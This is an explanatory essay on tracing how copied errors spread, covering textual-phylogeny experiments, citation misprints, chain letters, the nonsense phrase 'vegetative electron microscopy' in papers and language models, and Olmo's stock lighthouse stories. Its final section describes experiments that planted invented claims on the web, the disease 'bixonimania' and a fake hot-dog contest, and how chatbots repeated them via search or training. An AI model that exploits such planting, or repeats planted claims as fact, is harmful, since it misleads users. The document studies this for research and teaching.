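Three families are too few to show whether a method is good or succeeded by chance. In *Copystree*, Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018) collected 24 more through a copying game. Students at Sapienza University of Rome had up to three minutes to retype a passage, usually of about 85 words, in which the software had blotted out or deleted some letters. The next player might then get a damaged version of the retyped passage.

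The three algorithms' trees paired copies wrongly in 10% to 19% of sets of four on average, compared with about half for random trees. But 30% to 51% of the groups in the algorithms' trees contradicted the true history. The algorithms usually got the broad shape right but put many individual copies in the wrong place.

The players also misled tree-building programs in two ways. Some restored a damaged word to its correct spelling, which removed the evidence of an earlier mistake. Others independently replaced the same damaged word with the same wrong one. Pompei and colleagues show both in a single family of ten copies of a passage by Christopher Marlowe, so they are too common for a tracer to ignore.

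In all of these experiments, people copied a short text from beginning to end, and researchers could line up the copies word by word. Someone who repeats a claim on the web is more likely to take one sentence, reword it and put it in an article about something else. A program's score of 84% on *Parzival* is therefore weak evidence of how well it would place such an article in a copying history.

### Near-copies on the web

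Digital documents are a closer comparison. Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues (2016), in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, tried to recover the order of changes among near-duplicate texts, including versions of Wikipedia articles edited by internet users. Their method measures how different each pair of documents is, links the documents in the shortest possible network, and then identifies the root. It assumes that every document in the history is available, so if the original is missing, it still selects one of the surviving documents as the root.

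The hardest part was working out which text was copied from which. Pictures often contain a physical clue, because a cropped photograph probably derives from the full one. Text rarely does, because a writer can add an adjective as easily as delete one, and can correct a misspelling or introduce it. Giving some kinds of change more weight can help distinguish the original from the copy, but Marmerola and colleagues argue that the right weights differ from one set of documents to another. Other researchers have used timestamps, which may be missing or false.

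Zammit's rule for finding the root, from the same line of work, is to choose the document with the smallest total distance to all the others. This works when a text spreads evenly in all directions, but if each page is a copy of the previous one, the rule picks the middle page rather than the first. On the five Harnby pages it picks C, as the halfway-point method did, even though C already has the wrong opening year.

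Zammit also tested methods on artificial families built from Reuters news articles. A program made families of 10 to 50 documents by changing up to 5% of the words at each step, either by introducing and correcting misspellings or by swapping synonyms and adding or removing adjectives and adverbs. In a separate test with families of 20, the language model T5 paraphrased between 10% and 50% of the sentences. Every document was available and had only one source.

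Weighted phrase counts did better than word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. On texts altered with synonyms and paraphrases, the embedding methods almost never found the correct root, although the document they chose was usually only a few steps away. They got most of the links between documents right.

Surprisingly, the embedding methods became more accurate as the share of paraphrased sentences rose, probably because T5 paraphrased very lightly. It often changed only a few words in a sentence, and sometimes just replaced one with a synonym. These changes worked like copying errors, and more of them made the documents easier to tell apart. The test therefore doesn't show that the methods can reconstruct trees from thoroughly rewritten texts.

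### When language models do the copying

*Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) studied heavier rewriting, but over a single step of copying. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 invented news items from random headlines. Six other models then paraphrased each item, or rewrote it from a positive or negative point of view. In a simpler test, a program deleted one sentence at random. The researchers converted every text into an embedding and measured how close each copy's embedding was to the original's, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

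On average, the median of a group of copies was a good estimate of the source. The median of the paraphrases had a similarity of 0.961 to the original, while the individual models ranged from 0.845 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.954 for Llama 3. When the copies had sentences deleted, the median's similarity was 0.999. When they were rewritten with a slant, it was 0.980, almost the same as the 0.981 of the most faithful model, Phi-4-mini.

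Aguilar-Canto and colleagues compare relying on the most faithful model to Bédier's advice to follow the best manuscript. But they could identify that model only because they had the original text. Phi-4-mini was the most faithful when the models added a slant but only fourth of six when they paraphrased, so someone tracing a claim couldn't rely on the same model for both kinds of rewriting.

The experiment didn't test the direction of copying, since the researchers knew from the start that every rewrite came directly from the same source. But when they plotted the copies of individual items, the original was sometimes off to one side, and the copies had not drifted evenly in all directions. This is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can distort distances. If models tend to change a text in similar ways, though, choosing the most central page as the source would often be wrong.

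In the slanted rewrites, three models also wrote positively and three negatively, so their biases could partly cancel out, whereas websites that spread a false claim may all lean the same way. An embedding summarises a whole text in one set of numbers, which probably changes very little if a tunnel's length goes from 2,194 to 2,914 metres. High similarity to the source therefore doesn't guarantee that a text still contains the detail a tracer needs.

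### What missing pages do to a tree

Unrealistically few copies are missing from the artificial families. About three-quarters of the *Parzival* copies and 55% of the *Heinrichi* copies are available, compared with about 1% of medieval manuscripts in the simulations by Camps and colleagues.

The difference in losses determines how often a text and its source are both available. If every page had the same independent chance $p$ of surviving, a surviving page's direct source would also survive with probability $p$. That would happen more than half the time with *Heinrichi*'s losses and about once in a hundred times with medieval losses. In 117 real manuscript trees, Camps and colleagues found that only 2% of the links joined two surviving manuscripts. Editors often leave out copies of surviving manuscripts, which lowers the figure, but simulated trees that included every survivor gave between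 1% and 4.5%. A method that assumes every document is available, as text phylogeny does, would get nearly all the direct links wrong in such a family.

Losing a whole branch does more damage than losing the same number of pages from across the tree. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) illustrates how the reconstructed root then moves down from the original to a later copy. The same would happen at Harnby if pages A and B went offline. The remaining pages, C, D and E, all have the wrong opening year, so it would look like an original reading, and the reconstructed source would be identical to C.

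A lost branch sometimes leaves a trace in a surviving copy. If the scribe also consulted a manuscript from the lost branch, the copy may contain readings that can't be traced to its own branch. This mixing, called contamination, usually makes trees harder to draw, but here it shows that a branch is missing.

Some kinds of text are lost more often than others. Camps and Randon-Furling cite estimated loss rates for early printed books from Venice that range from 73% for a work of church law printed on parchment to 99.3% for popular tales of chivalry. Cheap, widely read books disappeared most often. A similar pattern is likely online, where a newspaper's archive may outlast the forum posts and personal websites that spread a rumour.

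About 1.2% of the Olmo 3 team's starting documents reached the final training mix, which is close to the estimate for medieval manuscripts. But the team deliberately removed near-copies, and a page is often a near-copy of its direct source. The documents left in a corpus are therefore especially likely to be connected only through pages that are missing from it. Discarded pages may still exist in the original crawl or in web archives, so someone tracing a claim should search those too.

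### A tree from 1918 and eight new manuscripts

Lost copies that turn up later can test a tree drawn without them. In 1918 the Dutch editors Verdam and Leendertz published a tree of ten witnesses to the *Martijn Trilogy*, a poem of 1,820 lines by the Flemish author Jacob van Maerlant. Scholars have since found eight more. In *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree* (2025), Moors and McCollum tried to fit all eighteen into one copying history.

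The test began with 116 places where the 1918 editors had considered the differences between witnesses important. A program based on the traditional shared-error method could draw a tree of the original ten witnesses only when set to tolerate a great deal of conflict. Even then, the tree had two main branches rather than the editors' three. With all eighteen witnesses, the program failed. Expanding the evidence to 435 places only increased the number of contradictions.

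A Bayesian program did better. It allowed the same change to happen more than once, accounted for the witnesses' dates, and sampled 100 million possible trees in each of four runs. The results broadly supported the 1918 account of the earliest copies. Manuscripts A and C, sometimes with B, separated from the rest near the top of the tree, and G and W were always each other's closest relatives. The historian Erik Kwakkel had found that one scribe copied both G and W in the monastery of Herne, which supports that pairing.

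Two of the runs used the 1918 editors' opinions about which readings were original. The other two gave every reading the same initial probability and reached similar results, so the agreement doesn't depend on using the editors' opinions as input. But nobody knows the true history of the poem, and both trees could contain the same mistake. The program also estimated that a typical scribe changed between 25% and 70% of the variable places in a single copy. Moors and McCollum call this suspiciously high and suggest that their assumptions about copying and loss were too strict, or that the program should not have split every branch in two.

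The new witnesses mainly changed the later part of the copying history. Six of the eight are small booklets, and they belong with fragments such as Z, which the 1918 editors dismissed as "worthless". Together they suggest that cheap copies spread quickly from Flanders to Brabant in the late fourteenth century. Manuscript B, which the editors valued partly for its age, is more than half a century younger than they thought.

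However, most of the booklets are incomplete, and the program couldn't place them precisely. One of them, Ant, preserves only about 5% of the 435 places where the witnesses differ. That is still about 20 places to compare, more than most web pages would have if they shared only one false sentence.

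## Case studies: errors followed through publications and into models

Someone tracing copying has even less to compare in a scientific paper's reference than in the booklet Ant. The volume, page number and year come to about ten digits, but repeated misprints in them are enough to reveal copying.

### Misprints in scientific references

In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used such misprints to estimate how many scientists look up the papers they cite. Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless. By late 2002 it had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 had a mistake in the volume, page number or year. Those 196 citations contained only 45 different mistakes, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

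So 151 of the 196 citations repeated a mistake that somebody else had already made. If the other 45 authors had all consulted the original paper, the share of authors who did so, $R$, would be the number of distinct misprints, $D$, divided by the total number of misprints, $T$:

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 23\%$$

It is generous to assume that all 45 consulted the original, since someone who copies a reference can also mistype it. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, give an argument that doesn't need the assumption. On average, authors copied each misprint about 3.4 times (151 divided by 45). A person copying a reference usually can't tell whether it has a misprint, so authors should copy correct references just as often. Each reference that came from the original would then have about 3.4 copies, which makes it one in 4.4, or 23% again. Copyists also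 add misprints of their own, but allowing for these barely changes the result. If $N$ is the total number of citations,

$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D} \approx 22\%$$

The 196 faulty citations therefore provide evidence about the other 4,105, which have no visible sign of copying.

The formula is exact only for an unlimited number of citations. Simulations with the actual numbers gave 15% for this paper and 10% to 49% across the twelve papers in the study. If the true rate is the same for all twelve, the best estimate is 18%, with a 95% probability that it is below 34%. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that scientists copy about 70% to 90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

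Critics objected that some misprints are easier to make than others, so different authors could make the same one by chance. About two-thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as a wrong digit, a missing digit or two neighbouring digits swapped. But a typical reference allows more than fifty such slips. If a particular slip had a probability of one in fifty, it should account for about four of the 196 misprints. It would need a probability of about 40% to occur 78 times by chance, which is hard to believe.

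Other objections are stronger. Some authors repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raises the first estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposedly faulty citations in the articles themselves and found that 16 were correct. Copying a reference also doesn't prove that someone hasn't read the paper, because a scientist may read it and later paste the reference from another list. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they can't rule this out. This hardly matters for tracing a claim, since the aim is to find out where the text came from.

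The method measures how much copying there was but usually not who copied from whom, though one type of misprint could reveal that too. Sometimes a reference is correct except for its page number, which is completely different from the true one. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that the citing author took the number from the neighbouring entry in the list being copied. If so, someone tracing the copying could look for a reference list in which the cited paper appears next to one with that page number.

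Several shared errors are better evidence of copying than one. *Theory of citing* describes an earlier study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who traced a quotation from a book by Ortega. Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted the passage. Six of the seven papers that cited the Coles and quoted the same passage had all three distortions.

### Chain letters and petitions

Copies of longer texts vary enough for researchers to attempt a full family tree. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) compared 33 versions of a chain letter that promised good luck to people who passed it on and threatened those who didn't. Bennett had collected them between 1980 and 1995. People seem to have photocopied each letter until it was barely legible, then retyped it, adding new mistakes. The 33 letters had 15 different titles and 25 different names for their supposed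 author.

A standard program that aligns texts from beginning to end did badly because two of the letters had their sentences in a different order. With those two removed, it still wrongly grouped three short letters, which had few differences because they had few words. Bennett and colleagues instead scored each pair of letters by how well they compressed together, as CompLearn does with whole texts. They built a tree from these scores and placed the root near one of the two oldest dated letters.

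The changes along the tree make sense as copying errors. In most of the early letters, a General Welch "lost his life". In the later ones, he is Gene Welch, who "lost his wife", and "his death" has changed to "her death" to match. Welch receives $775,000 in the early letters, $7,755,000 in one later group, and $7,755 in another. The simplest explanation is that someone added a digit and someone else then dropped three zeros, which suggests that the group with $7,755 is the most recent.

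One letter, L28, doesn't fit the tree. Most of its text belongs to a late branch, but it has "Gen. Welch" and a sum of $70,000 from the early letters. Bennett and colleagues conclude that somebody probably had two letters at hand when writing L28 or a closely related letter, and a tree can't represent a letter with two sources.

The blog post *Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019) objects to the use of compression because two letters can compress well together just by preserving the original wording, even if they are not closely related. The post's network plot of the same scores shows a few clear groups, but the letters as a whole do not form much of a tree. The objection is a good one, and a compression program did little better than guessing on *Heinrichi*, where the true history is known. The changes to Welch's name, wife and money are better evidence than the scores, although Bennett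 and colleagues used the compression tree to find them.

Email petitions are easier to trace because people add their names to the end of the list before forwarding it, so each copy lists, in order, the signers who passed it on. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, searched mailing-list archives for a 2002–2003 petition against the coming war in Iraq. That petition and another they studied, about funding for US public broadcasting, began as hoaxes or misunderstandings, but almost everyone who signed them seems to have thought they were genuine.

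Researchers found 637 copies of the Iraq petition with different lists of names. They linked two names if one directly followed the other on any list. The result had 19,302 names and 19,784 links, but a tree with that many names can have only 19,301 links. The extra 483 arose because people had reordered, deleted or duplicated parts of the list. An algorithm removed the extra links and kept the ones found in the most copies. The researchers then removed names that no longer led to a posted copy, which left 18,119 names.

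Half of the people in the tree were at least 288 steps from the first signer, and 94% had exactly one successor. This long, narrow shape was strange because the few copies with full address lists showed that people usually forwarded the petition to many others at once.

Most of the strangeness came from how the researchers found the copies. Only 620 people in the tree had posted the petition where a search could find it. Each posted copy shows the whole chain back to the first signer but none of the side branches in which nobody posted. Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell proved in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations* that if posting is rare enough, the visible part of almost any tree consists mainly of long single chains. The main condition is a limit on how many successors each person can have.

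They also estimated how many signers the tree was missing. Of the 18,119 signers in the tree, 557 are at the ends of chains and are visible only because they posted. The other 17,562 are visible because somebody further along posted, so they are a fairer sample of how often signers post. Of these, 63 posted, or about 0.36%. If the 620 people who posted were 0.36% of all signers, there were about 173,000 signers, nearly ten times as many as the tree contains.

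The odd shape may also arise because the petitions researchers study are exceptional. Most petitions die out quickly, and the few that reach enough people to attract attention may have spread in an unusual way. *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads* (Gómez, 2012) calls this the selection bias hypothesis.

Misspelled names add another difficulty, because the researcher has to decide whether "John Smith Santa Monica Calif" on one list and "John Smith Santa Monica USA" on another are the same person. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008) treated two names as the same if they followed the same person on the list and differed by only a few letters. In *Summarizing Diverging String Sequences, with Applications to Chain-Letter Petitions*, Commins, Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2020) instead look for the tree with the lowest total penalty, adding one point for each corrected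 letter and a fixed number of points, $\lambda$, for each additional person. A low $\lambda$ turns every spelling mistake into a new person, while a very high one merges different people. On artificial petitions, the new method's trees had lower penalties than those of the 2008 method over a range of settings. Commins and colleagues left tests on real petitions for later work.

### A nonsense phrase with two origins

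In 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is common in laboratories. Biologists use "vegetative" to describe bacterial cells that are growing, as opposed to dormant spores.

According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025), the chemist then told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspicious papers, about the phrase. Magazinov found several more examples through Google Scholar, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. He also found a possible source, a 1959 article printed in two columns. On one page, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them into "vegetative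 electron microscopy". Magazinov suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase from the faulty scan and put it into machine-written text, which a network of fraudulent authors then reused.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the column error to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found a second, unrelated origin in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, which used the phrase in English abstracts and captions. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

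The evidence for the column error is good. Anyone can check the old pages, and Retraction Watch notes that a Google search for the phrase brought up the 1959 article, so some digital copy probably contains the faulty reading. This doesn't show that any later author got the phrase from such a copy.

The translation error is more of an inference. The similarity of the two Farsi words makes it plausible, but Snoswell and colleagues don't cite a Farsi draft in which someone made the mistake. In one of the later papers, the publisher MDPI corrected "vegetative" to "scanning". This supports the explanation only weakly, because "scanning" is the natural correction however the mistake arose. The dates are more useful, since OpenAI's GPT-3, the first model known to produce the phrase, came out in 2020 and can't have written papers published in 2017 and 2019.

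The phrase may have arisen more than twice, because it may be an easy slip for somebody translating from Farsi, and several translators could have made it independently. An editor applying the shared-error method would probably have assigned all 22 papers to one lost source. Chiesa's test is whether two copyists are likely to make an error separately, and two people working only in English would be very unlikely to produce the same meaningless technical term. A tree in which the phrase arose only once would connect the Iranian papers to an American journal from the 1950s that their authors may never have seen.

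The phrase is identical in both lines of descent, so telling them apart would require other shared details, such as the same unusual sentence around the phrase.

It is also unclear how the phrase got into the papers published in the 2020s. An AI model may have supplied it, as Magazinov suspected. Authors may also have made the translation error again, or copied from the earlier papers. The wastewater paper appears to match a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale. Springer Nature retracted the paper over a compromised peer review, among other concerns. If one business produced several of the papers, it could have reused its own text without using a model.

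The concentration of Iranian authors also counts somewhat against AI as the main route, because people all over the world use the same models and the phrase should have appeared more widely. The timing also raises doubt, since the chemist commented on the wastewater paper in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month. GPT-3 was already available, but far fewer people used it.

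Publishers' responses may have helped the phrase survive. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper, a spokesperson replied that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues. But an official explanation like this can persuade later authors that a mistake is a real term, which leaves them no reason to correct it.

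### Dating an error by comparing models

To find out when the phrase entered AI systems, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations of one passage all gave the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase.

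In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger says that the error appears only in models from GPT-3 onwards, "so we know kind of when this must have happened". If an older model lacks an error and a newer one has it, the error probably entered the training data in between. This method is attractive because it needs no access to the training text.

This works best if the models differ only in the date of their training text, but these models differed in much more. GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare passages, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training text without GPT-2 memorising it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, so the phrase could have been on the web for years without being in either collection. BERT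 was also trained to fill gaps in sentences rather than to continue them, so its result isn't directly comparable with those of the GPT models.

The test supports the conclusion that GPT-3's training text contained the phrase, but it is very weak evidence of when the phrase first appeared online. A better test would compare models of the same size and design, trained on successive versions of one collection. The first model to produce an error would then give a reasonable estimate of when the error entered that collection.

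Snoswell and colleagues tested models with text from the old papers, which showed whether a model had memorised something like the faulty scan. A model that had memorised it could still write "scanning electron microscopy" when somebody asked for help with a chemistry paper. The team doesn't report testing requests like that, which would be closer to how an author might have picked up the phrase.

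Snoswell and colleagues identify Common Crawl, the public web archive, as the most likely way the phrase reached GPT-3. They infer this from lists of sources. OpenAI named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper, and Freethink says the team could make the connection only because of that. But the team doesn't point to a page in the archive that contains the phrase, and notes that most researchers lack the computing power to search it. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on other collections, including books. Common Crawl is a sensible guess, but Freethink goes too far in saying the team has "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory.

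GPT-3 came out late enough that its training text could have included both the scans and the Iranian paper from 2017, so it may have learned the phrase from both. The scans are the likelier source of its answers, because the test passages were about bacteria, and a model that had learned the phrase only from the Iranian papers would have been less likely to produce it there. But this is not conclusive, since "vegetative" is a normal word in texts about bacteria.

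The newest models in the test date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. A positive result would also mean less now, because the phrase has become famous and a recent model may have learned it from news articles about the error, including the one by Snoswell and colleagues. They also note that a filter that removed every document with the phrase would remove the articles that explain why it is wrong.

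### A lighthouse keeper in open training data

Outsiders can't search GPT-3's training text to check any of this, but they can search Olmo 3's. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did so in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* to look for the source of a stock story that many models tell. The story is fiction rather than a false claim, but tracing it involves the same steps.

Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for 5,000 stories each, using short requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and the word "lighthouse", which appeared in more than half the stories.

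They then looked for the words in places where Olmo could have learned them. The table shows how often five of the eleven words occur per million words in Olmo's own stories, the fiction from its post-training, fiction from its pretraining web pages, and 2,700 recent English novels.

| Word | Olmo's stories | Post-training fiction | Web fiction | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
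| Lighthouse | 1,959 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 893 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Keeper | 714 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Mara | 85 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, so Olmo probably learned to use them in post-training. But their frequency in those stories doesn't fully explain how often Olmo uses them. Olmo wrote "Elara" about 60 times as often as it appeared in the stories, and "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words.

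The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the requests were so short. Much of the post-training fiction answers requests for something specific, such as a story about characters from a video game, where a lighthouse keeper would be out of place. A better comparison would use only the training examples that asked for a story without specifying a subject. If most of those had lighthouses, the gap would be smaller. Hamilton and Mimno found similar behaviour with more detailed requests, but they don't give figures.

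Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* names WildChat as a possible source. WildChat is a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it supplied most of the stories in Olmo's post-training. Whether WildChat looks responsible depends on how one counts. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

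| Source | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and collections derived from it | 59,276 | 2.6% | 1,540 |
| Preference data | 4,990 | 8.1% | 400 |
| Requests written for invented personas | 3,988 | 6.9% | 280 |
| Requests with several constraints | 1,650 | 20.4% | 340 |
| UltraFeedback | 341 | 13.8% | 50 |
| WildGuardMix | 101 | 22.8% | 20 |

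WildChat supplied about half of the stories with these words, more than any other source. Elsewhere in the paper, Hamilton and Mimno give a higher count of 1,803 for WildChat, which would be nearly 60% of the total. But even the higher count is only 3.0% of WildChat's stories, while between 6% and 8% of the stories in the other sources combined had one of the words. If Olmo had been trained only on WildChat, its training data would have had an even smaller share of lighthouse stories.

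The density also rises through post-training, from 3.0% in the sample answers to 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9% in the final stage of training with rewards. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with these powerful training methods. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters or have adult content, and Olmo rarely writes adult content. They suggest that if training steers a model away from copyrighted characters and adult material, it may be left with harmless stories about lighthouse keepers. They leave this explanation for future work to test.

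This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. For examples with a preferred and a rejected answer, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. If the rejected answers had just as many lighthouses, preference training would not obviously have encouraged them. Removing the 3,053 stories and repeating the post-training would test the explanation decisively. Hamilton and Mimno have published a list of the documents, so another team with enough computing power could try it.

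The other three models are harder to explain because their training data is private. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably learned from similar preference data, but the choice of names complicates this a little. Gemini strongly favoured Elias, GPT-5.4 Mini favoured Mara and Olmo favoured Elara. Claude hardly used any of the three, yet it mentioned lighthouses more often than the others. A shared source could explain the lighthouse setting, but something in each company's training must have affected the names.

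Even for Olmo, the search doesn't trace the lighthouse stories to their origin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the chatbot replies in WildChat, so some of the stories Olmo learned from came from those models, and it is unknown where they got them.

Gizmodo's article also contains a small error that could help trace copying. It says Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two-thirds of the stories. In the paper, 66.6% is the share of stories with "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse" in some combination, and the name Elias appears in only 26.5%. If another article makes the same error, its author may well have relied on Gizmodo or on a source both used.

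### Which errors get traced

"Vegetative electron microscopy" was unusually easy to follow. The phrase has no correct use, so almost every paper that contains it has the error, and a search for the exact phrase finds these papers. A search for "2,914" would return many pages unrelated to the Harnby tunnel and miss pages that describe the tunnel only as "nearly three kilometres long".

The tools for finding such errors tend to catch ones that people have already noticed. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, checks 130 million articles every week for odd phrases and other signs of fraud or misused AI. It now checks for "vegetative electron microscopy", but only because a chemist happened to notice the phrase first. Freethink points out that completion tests have the same limitation, since researchers can test only for errors they already know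 about.

Someone who fails to trace an ordinary wrong date or number probably won't publish the attempt, so the published cases are a poor guide to how often tracing succeeds or how a typical false claim reaches a model. They are still good evidence of what can happen. In the microscopy case, two unrelated mistakes produced the same strange phrase, which is reason enough to be cautious about treating any single shared error as evidence of copying.

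The misprint study is less selective, because Simkin and Roychowdhury counted every misprint in the database for each paper, including those that nobody had copied. But they had to choose famous papers, since others had too few misprints to analyse. They estimate that authors consult the original more often when a paper has few citations, because there are fewer reference lists to copy from. For papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, they estimate that about 33% of citing authors on average consulted the original, compared with roughly 20% for the famous papers.

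## Invented claims planted on the web

A person who invents a claim and posts it online knows who first made it, when and in what words. If a chatbot later repeats the claim, that person only has to work out how it got from the page to the answer. Similarly, publishers of maps and directories have long planted false entries to catch rivals who copied them.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to leave "breadcrumbs" to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language model.

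The name "bixonimania" first appeared in a post on the blogging site Medium on 16 March 2024, and a second post followed. Two preprints, papers posted online before peer review, came next. Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues' *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went online on 26 April, and Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May. The authors are fictional, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The first preprint includes thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy and the words "this entire paper is made up". The second describes its participants as "made-up individuals".

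Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024 in which Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. Copilot answered on 13 April, according to da Costa's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, and Gemini answered the same day, according to NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition*. Both articles imply that the chatbots picked up the disease from the preprints. But Osmanovic Thunström's team submitted the first preprint on 15 April, and it did not appear online until 26 April. If the date of Copilot's answer is right, its source must have been the blog posts.

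Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, gave a more specific answer, that one person in 90,000 has bixonimania. The first preprint contains that figure and the second doesn't, which would normally suggest that the first was the source. However, the earliest Medium post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may well have given the same number, and it is no longer at its original address. If each document had given a different number, the source would have been clear.

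Some of the questions put to the chatbots already contained the word "bixonimania". A model that has never seen a word can still make up a definition, and "intriguing and relatively rare" would suit almost any invented disease. Nothing in the name suggests blue light, so Gemini's mention of it is better evidence of copying, unless the question mentioned it too. Asking about a second invented disease that nobody had posted about would have shown how much the chatbots were making up.

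Osmanovic Thunström also described the symptoms without naming the disease. The chatbot's answers first listed conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and included bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. This is strong evidence that the text she planted had reached the chatbot, since a model is very unlikely to produce the same invented name by chance.

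In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called bixonimania an "emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and said that research on the mechanism was underway. They cited the second preprint, whose abstract ends by calling for research into the underlying mechanisms. The abstract does not state that the study is invented, but it mentions skin types Q and Z, and the scale runs from I to VI. Whoever wrote the sentence in *Cureus* may have read only the abstract or relied on a summary.

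That sentence mentioned the disease without any of the jokes, so a reader who found bixonimania in *Cureus* had no obvious sign of a hoax. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, but she doesn't compare their answers from before and after the citation.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Nature* ran Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content", and it has also taken down the first.

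### A contest repeated within a day

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first and cited an invented event, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overview summaries above Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

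No company can crawl a new page, train a large model on it and release the model in a day, so the chatbots must have found Germain's page by searching the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the hoax under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which wrongly suggests that the page reached the chatbots through training.

The argument from speed also applies to bixonimania, though less strongly. Copilot's answer came four weeks after the first blog post, which is still very little time to train and release a large model, and both Copilot and Gemini could search the web. Osmanovic Thunström designed her experiment with training data and Common Crawl in mind, but the earliest answers probably came from search.

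Germain chose a subject with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article naming herself champion, the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that more pages supported his claim by then, including his own BBC story, even though that story explained that the contest was fake. This is his guess, and the companies may also have changed their systems after the story appeared.

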